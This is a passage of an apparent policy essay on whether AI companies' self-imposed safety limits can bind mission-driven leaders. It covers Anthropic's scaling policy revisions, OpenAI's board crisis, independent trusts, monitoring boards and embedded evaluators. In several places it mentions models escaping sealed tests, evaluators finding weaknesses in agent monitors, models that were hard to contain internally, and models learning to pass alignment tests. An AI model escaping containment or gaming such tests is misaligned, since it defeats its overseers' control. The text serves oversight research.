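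Rotblat wrote this forty years later, from memory, as a lifelong campaigner against nuclear weapons, and he never surveyed his colleagues. But Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, remembered something similar. He said in a documentary decades afterwards that he could not understand why he had not left when Germany was defeated, and that nobody he knew had suggested stopping. Saving lives in the Pacific was a serious reason to continue, whatever one thinks of the bombings, but many of the scientists had joined for a different reason.

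The Soviet Union could also serve as a new rival. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. If a project's leaders can name a new rival whenever the old one drops out, the argument that a worse rival would build the technology anyway never gives them a reason to stop.

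The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the Allies could not see inside Germany's laboratories. In 1942 the German army gave up on building a bomb in time for the war, more than two years before Rotblat learned of it. AI developers know far more about their competitors, who publish papers and sell their models, though they know less about unreleased systems and secret military work. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies are clearly still competing. Rotblat's case is therefore weak evidence about whether AI developers' rivals are real, but it is better evidence that people may continue a project after their stated reason for it has disappeared.

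The project also faced a kind of control risk. Early on, some of its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, had told her he would not have gone ahead if the chance was more than about three in a million. He thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The physicist Hans Bethe later said that Buck had misunderstood, because calculations had ruled the danger out. If her account is right, Compton would accept only a very small risk, even with the Nazis as the rival. The figure Hubinger gave for AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

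## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million, if Pearl Buck reported it correctly, was a private rule that nobody outside the project could enforce. Since 2023, AI companies have published their own limits, and some have given a board or trust power over the founders. A published limit is a precommitment, a rule that a company adopts to bind its own later decisions. Mission-driven developers will most want to break it when they are surest that lives depend on going ahead, so it has to bind people who sincerely believe they are right.

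### Four tests

A check is more likely to survive that kind of conviction if it passes four tests:

1. Its trigger is fixed in advance and observable.
2. The decision lies with someone who does not share the mission's rewards, such as money, status or the satisfaction of success.
3. The evidence does not pass only through believers.
4. Weakening the rule is slow or costly.

Suppose a company wants a rule for launching AI agents. The table gives an invented version that fails each test and one that passes.

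| Test | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Stop if the agent seems dangerous | Stop if the agent escapes from a sealed test even once in 1,000 runs |
| Decision | The chief executive decides | A panel with no shares in the company decides |
| Evidence | The team that built the agent summarises the results | The panel reads the logs and chooses some of the tests |
| Weakening | The board can change the rule overnight | Changes take effect after six months' public notice |

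Research on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to others, gives some support to the first three tests. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and found that accountability often fails to improve judgment and sometimes makes it worse. Accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people knew before forming an opinion that they would have to justify it, and did not know what their audience thought. The audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reached their decision, and entitled to ask for their reasons.

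In one of Tetlock's experiments, students read the evidence in a murder case. The evidence they saw first had the most influence on their verdict, unless they knew from the start that they would have to justify it. Other studies found that people who know their audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and that people who have already committed themselves defend their choice when asked for reasons. An engineer who must justify a launch to a chief executive who obviously wants it may therefore think no more carefully than one who doesn't have to justify it to anyone.

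Most participants in these experiments were students with little at stake, and the researchers measured how people think, not whether an institution can stop them. The research also has little bearing on the fourth test, which rests on simple logic. If a company can drop a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the rule will prevent only what the company had little desire to do.

The case for an independent decision-maker also appears in the history of nuclear safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and use the idea of an arms race to justify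 lower standards.

Each test has a drawback. A fixed trigger can stop a harmless model or miss a danger nobody foresaw, and an outsider may understand the technology less well than the people who built it. If rules are slow to change, a company may be stuck with a bad one. Anthropic later cited the first of these problems to explain why it changed its policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required its own safeguards. If a model became capable enough to need safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had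 done so.

The 2023 policy came fairly close to a fixed trigger, since Anthropic described in advance the abilities that would require a higher safety level. But the company designed the tests, ran them and judged the results. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had created to help choose the company's directors.

From the start, the policy also had an exception that rivals' actions could trigger. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any frontier developer that passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case.

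In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter security level to a model, Anthropic narrowed that level so that it no longer covered theft by some of the company's own staff. The change may have been realistic, because a determined insider is very hard to stop, but a company is only weakly bound by a standard it can redefine the week before the standard applies.

### The 2026 revision

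In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, giving three main reasons. The science of testing models was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had come to prioritize growth over safety, so they had not adopted the rules Anthropic had hoped to inspire. And some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a major state, might be impossible for any single company to provide. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

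Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy still includes a duty to delay, but that duty depends on the company's lead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which Anthropic is two months ahead and its safeguards fail. The company would have to delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it had used up its lead. If its lead were only two weeks, the same danger would require a delay of at most two weeks.

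Critics replied that the promise was supposed to withstand competition. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's best answer is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones, and that an honest plan is better than a promise it would break. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but the change also shows that the rule could not bind Anthropic once its leaders had accepted an argument against it.

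The revision improved the evidence available to outsiders. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a roadmap of dated safety goals. One goal, in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, but the criterion was specific enough that it could have failed. The goal was unlikely to conflict with building more capable models, so meeting it is weak evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise that did conflict.

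### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. The company fears that its staff could then lose track of how it builds its own models. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling for the policy to apply, so it does not have to wait until the doubling happens.

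Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock listing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a big acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

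Allowing for expectations is sensible because test results describe only past research, but it makes the trigger harder to observe. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, publish its forecasts or give a date for the acceleration. To its credit, the company used its judgment to announce a danger early. The same wording would let a more optimistic management wait, and outsiders would be no better able to check.

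Anthropic responded to meeting the threshold mainly by planning closer monitoring. This includes recording all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and testing its models' aims more thoroughly. On 19 October it had also announced a separate framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

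Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to monitor the use of AI to improve AI rather than stop it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to make money this way, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If he is right, Anthropic's business plan depends on something its own policy treats as a hazard.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

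In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

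A rival's release is easy to observe, and having to announce a lower standard is some deterrent to adopting one. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's system is high-risk, whether the safeguards are comparable and whether its own change is harmless. If several companies had such clauses, the least careful developer could lead all the others to lower their standards, even if each stayed a little safer than the rival it was responding to.

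The clause that lets a company lower its safeguards because a rival has done so makes more sense for misuse than for control risk. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a weapon, blocking the same instructions may protect few people. But a second AI system that could escape control is an additional danger, so lowering its safeguards would add to the total risk.

### The promise to stop

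In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise is probably sincere. But it takes effect only if the people whose judgment it should check change their minds. They would also see most of the evidence before anyone else, and could change the promise without asking anybody.

Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that safe AI is possible and promises to stop if its confidence falls below 50 per cent. Warning signs then appear, such as models that deceive their testers, and each sign is twice as likely if safe AI is impossible. By Bayes' rule, an impartial developer would stop after four signs, when its confidence would have fallen to 36 per cent. A developer who partly explains each sign away, treating it as only 1.2 times as likely, would still be 81 per cent sure after four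 signs and could continue until the thirteenth without breaking its promise.

The promise also sets a low standard for going ahead, because someone can think that safe AI is possible in principle and still expect current methods to fail. Evan Hubinger's view that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would not trigger the promise, since someone might still find one.

Anthropic's strategy depends heavily on the belief that good practice can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe this because otherwise the company could not justify competing at the frontier. That gives its leaders a motive to keep believing it, though they could still be right.

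A broad promise has some advantages over a precise one. Nobody can list in advance every discovery that ought to stop a company, and employees can quote a public promise back to their chief executive. The promise would be a stronger check, though, if Anthropic named some results that would count against safe AI and let someone with no stake in the company decide whether they had occurred.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

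OpenAI's board once came close to that kind of independent decision-maker. A non-profit controlled the company, the outside directors held no shares, and the board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. One of the four directors, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, signed it too. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

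Employees supported Altman only partly out of loyalty to him and belief in the mission. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. The directors explained their decision badly, so staff had little evidence to judge it by. A law firm that later reviewed the episode concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore poor evidence that staff would protect a leader who had hidden a dangerous test result. It does show that independent directors need support from employees or some outside authority.

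OpenAI has since restructured. Under its 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general, a safety committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can halt the release of a model. Unlike the directors in 2023, the committee can object to a launch without trying to remove the chief executive.

### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so American law lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company set up the trust because this legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested.

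When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general shareholder vote elects the other three, and that the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of that vote. Ordinary investors, who might push for faster launches, cannot outvote either group.

The founders have much more money at stake than the trustees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave them about $4 billion. A founder who keeps the pledge may still care a great deal about having more to give away.

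Trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from founders and investors. Their independence has weak points, however. They must notify a board committee of new appointments, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In August one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a similar prospect could affect another trustee's decisions.

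The trust also works indirectly, by electing directors, who oversee the managers who decide what to train. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not a safety body, and its members are better known for public health, national security, economics and physics than for AI. They could still judge evidence well if they receive it. In an early October forum post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not check what trustees were entitled to see.

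It may also be possible to overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can now overrule it if employees join them. Anthropic planned a special class of employee stock that would break ties on some issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Employees could therefore decide the outcome of a serious dispute, as they did at OpenAI.

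### Staff who object

Employees see dangers earlier than trustees or regulators, and some do not share their leaders' confidence. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many colleagues no longer thought these models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

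OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of staff agree with them. But the number of sources makes it hard to dismiss them as a few malcontents, and neither company disputed that the fears existed.

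Other employees have objected in public without opposing their employers. More than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter in 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines that The AI Daily Brief collected. The signers asked for government support for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter put pressure on governments and gave cautious staff a way to find one another. But signing it carried little risk at a company that had endorsed it, and it did not require either company to slow down first.

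Resigning is a greater sacrifice for the employee, but it doesn't always give outsiders more information. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, but he did not accuse the company of breaking a particular rule, so outsiders had nothing specific to investigate. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

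Departures can also make a company more confident. In the earlier selection example, the staff's average estimate of the chance of disaster was 5.6 per cent. If half of the more worried employees resign, the average falls to 4 per cent, even though nobody has become less worried. The economist Albert Hirschman described in 1970 how fewer people remain to complain about a fault when those who care most about it can easily leave.

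Reporting a specific danger is more useful than leaving in general protest, but companies can make it expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the press reported on such agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released former staff from the clauses that barred criticism.

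Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has banned companies from punishing some employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who finds a problem while training a model may have to rely on more general laws. Employees must also recognise the danger, and colleagues who share their belief in the company's mission may persuade them that it is normal, as happened at Theranos.

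A protected report can bypass managers who do not want to hear it, so it helps most with the test about evidence. It helps less if nobody has the power to act on it. A warning can also get lost even when nobody is afraid to speak, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. This is the clearest example so far of a company slowing itself down. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that CEO Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was willing to extend the delay if necessary,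 and that he also announced an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

This is evidence against the view that mission and competition always override caution. Anthropic acted alone, and no law required it to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

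In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates a much smaller effect on the race. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how fast AI will advance. The table gives the group's median estimates, including one for a longer wait that Amodei wants governments to impose.

| Measure | How much later the capabilities arrive |
|---|---|
| One training run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
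| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

The training delay has so little effect because other research continues, so staff can keep finding better methods while they wait and use them in the postponed run. Delaying the use of new models for research interrupts the process that speeds everything up, each time a new model appears. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. His group also wants a much longer slowdown, but he welcomed the 14-day wait, which suggests he was not simply looking for fault.

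If two to three days is about right, Anthropic gave up less of its lead than six weeks implies, and the delay would do less harm to patients. At the rate in the earlier worked example, a wait of two and a half days would cause about 41,000 deaths, compared with 0.7 million for six weeks, assuming that cures depend on the same capabilities.

But the estimate measures only how far the delay postpones dangerous AI, not what Anthropic achieves in the meantime. Six weeks spent making a model much harder to steal could be worth more than a year in which nobody does anything useful. Anthropic has not yet shown how much safer the work has made the model.

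The delay passes few of the four tests. Amodei described a higher standard for alignment and security but gave no measurable result that would end the delay. Anthropic's managers chose when it started and can choose when it ends. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the pause was just a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle on a fake pause. An assessor with access to the company's computing records could check whether the pause was real without relying on a whistleblower.

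## Checks held by people outside the company

Doctors who test a new treatment are in a similar position to mission-driven developers. They usually believe the treatment works, and patients may die while the doctors wait for proof. Since the 1960s, medical researchers have increasingly asked a separate group of experts to monitor a trial's results and recommend when to stop the trial.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

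In the 1980s, many heart specialists expected drugs such as encainide and flecainide to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out their reasoning. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which sometimes turn into a fatal loss of rhythm, and the drugs suppressed those extra beats.

American regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. Early safety data had already linked the drug to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a trial to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. Some doctors refused to enrol patients because they thought giving anyone a placebo would be wrong.

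The design favoured the drugs. Patients first took encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and only the three-quarters whose extra beats subsided went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were taking. In April 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The researchers published the results that August, after following patients for ten months on average.

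| Result | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from rhythm problems | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but made patients 2.5 times as likely to die. Few doctors could have noticed this in their own practice, because some deaths are expected after a heart attack and a doctor with 20 patients on the drugs would see only one or two die in ten months. On placebo, about one patient in 33 died over the same period. Moricizine was tested in a second trial, which also ended early because more patients died on the drug.

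*Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes the trial as "both disappointing and hugely influential". *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's account, in which drug companies' money helped create the doctors' confidence. If he is right, the doctors could have sincerely held a belief that suited the companies' business.

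### How a monitoring board works

The members of a monitoring board do not treat the trial's patients and should have no financial interest in the drug. A statistician shows them the results for each group, which the researchers running the trial do not see. The board then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

The board needs a stopping rule fixed in advance, because early results can vary a lot by chance. If a drug does nothing and the board looks at the results five times, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one look will show a difference that passes the usual 5 per cent test. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule that requires very strong evidence early on and less later. The table gives their limits for five looks in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance.

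| Look | Difference needed to stop (standard errors) | Chance of one this large if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The heart trial had its own limits, but the difference between 56 deaths and 22 is about 3.9 standard errors. Under this rule, a board that saw that difference would have continued the trial at the first look and stopped it at any later one.

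The heart specialists were confident in the drugs, and hardly anyone expected them to cause deaths, so the trial's designers first planned to test only whether the drugs reduced deaths. The board also adopted a limit for harm before it saw the results.

When a drug company funds a trial, it usually appoints and pays the monitoring board and makes the final decision on the board's advice, which limits the board's independence. But the company would be rash to ignore that advice, because ethics committees can halt the trial and regulators can refuse to approve the drug.

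AI developers could give a similar board access to a training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so the board could test each copy and recommend stopping if the results exceeded a limit. Suppose the limit is one escape from a sealed test in 1,000 test runs. If the model really escaped that often, the chance of seeing no escapes in 3,000 test runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Seeing none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate was lower, provided the model behaved the same way outside the tests.

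That proviso is hard to verify. The heart trial counted deaths, but AI tests mostly measure stand-ins for safety, just as extra heartbeats were once used as a stand-in for the risk of sudden death. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to pass them. A board overseeing AI may also have to act before the first serious loss of control, whereas a medical board can wait for a few dozen deaths.

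### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Few outside checks have been tested in a randomised trial. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which was supposed to visit three times and measure emissions.

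The plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the rules required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers and the state regulator changed the system for half of the 473 plants in the study, which they picked at random:

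1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate those visits showed them to be.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The changes cut these false reports by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better incentives improved reporting without a change of auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced it most.

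Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The auditors under the old system were mostly protecting their income rather than a cause, so the trial is better evidence about dishonesty than about sincere mistakes. Even so, taking the choice of auditor away from the plant would remove the influence that choice gives its managers, whether they are dishonest or sincerely believe in their cause.

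A similar scheme for AI might charge every frontier developer a levy, assign evaluators by lot and have a second team repeat one test in five. If an evaluator misreported ten tests, there would be an 89 per cent chance that the second team repeated at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so there would be few to choose from. The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to act on honest audits, because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

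### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Companies already publish reports on their own risks, but Amodei acknowledges that a company still chooses what to leave out.

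Anthropic made the commitment without waiting for its rivals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. The company thinks evaluators should not own shares in the business they assess.

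METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. In August METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it could survive without any one company's goodwill. But it could not do this kind of work without access, which Anthropic controls.

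Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, so Accenture, unlike METR, has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November the company signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. A six-person team from Apollo, for example, has four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. It will see selected models, training data and monitoring records. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

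Outsiders have already found problems that the companies' own staff had missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee did the same at Anthropic in March and also found weaknesses. In both cases the company had invited the attack and could fix the faults without delaying a product, so neither case tested how it would respond to a finding that interfered with its plans.

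### What METR found at Anthropic

Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give a better idea of how the company takes criticism. The first concerned a February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence, but later tests had supported the conclusion.

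In the public version of the August report, Anthropic also stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it called a figure above two "plausible", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

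Brinsa reports that METR suggested describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative. The difference matters because the threshold in Anthropic's own policy is a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

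"Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a literal statement. Someone who wanted the answer to be below two could easily have chosen the phrase, but so could a careful writer who believed the estimate was too high. No evidence shows which it was. An outsider with both versions could see the difference between them without knowing the writer's motive.

METR made its own estimate after about eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and around fifteen interviews. It judged that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. METR changed its view because of the evidence, which counts in favour of its honesty.

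Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may have hastened the announcement, but the company had already begun revising its warnings to investors.

Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which fits best.

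The terms vary from one assessment to another. The October review in the table is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR. They had agreed to do the review before the company offered deeper access.

| Assessment | What the outsiders saw | What the company could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
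| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
| METR on acceleration, November | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it was missing |
| Apollo at OpenAI, now under way | Selected models, data and records | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

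Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction makes it harder for one mistaken employee to mislead the public, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what a worried employee can make public through Apollo.

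### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of oversight: internal monitoring, internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

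*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December each must form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

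The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before any minimum standards exist, and the companies will write those standards. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also does not define who may be an auditor or what makes one independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. The ordinary audit system in Gujarat failed even though it had qualifications, term limits and penalties for bad auditors.

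The agreement does have some value. Because the deadline is public, it will be obvious if a company hires no auditor. Laws can also strengthen an auditor's position more easily once the auditor is working inside the company.

### Laws on disclosure and launches

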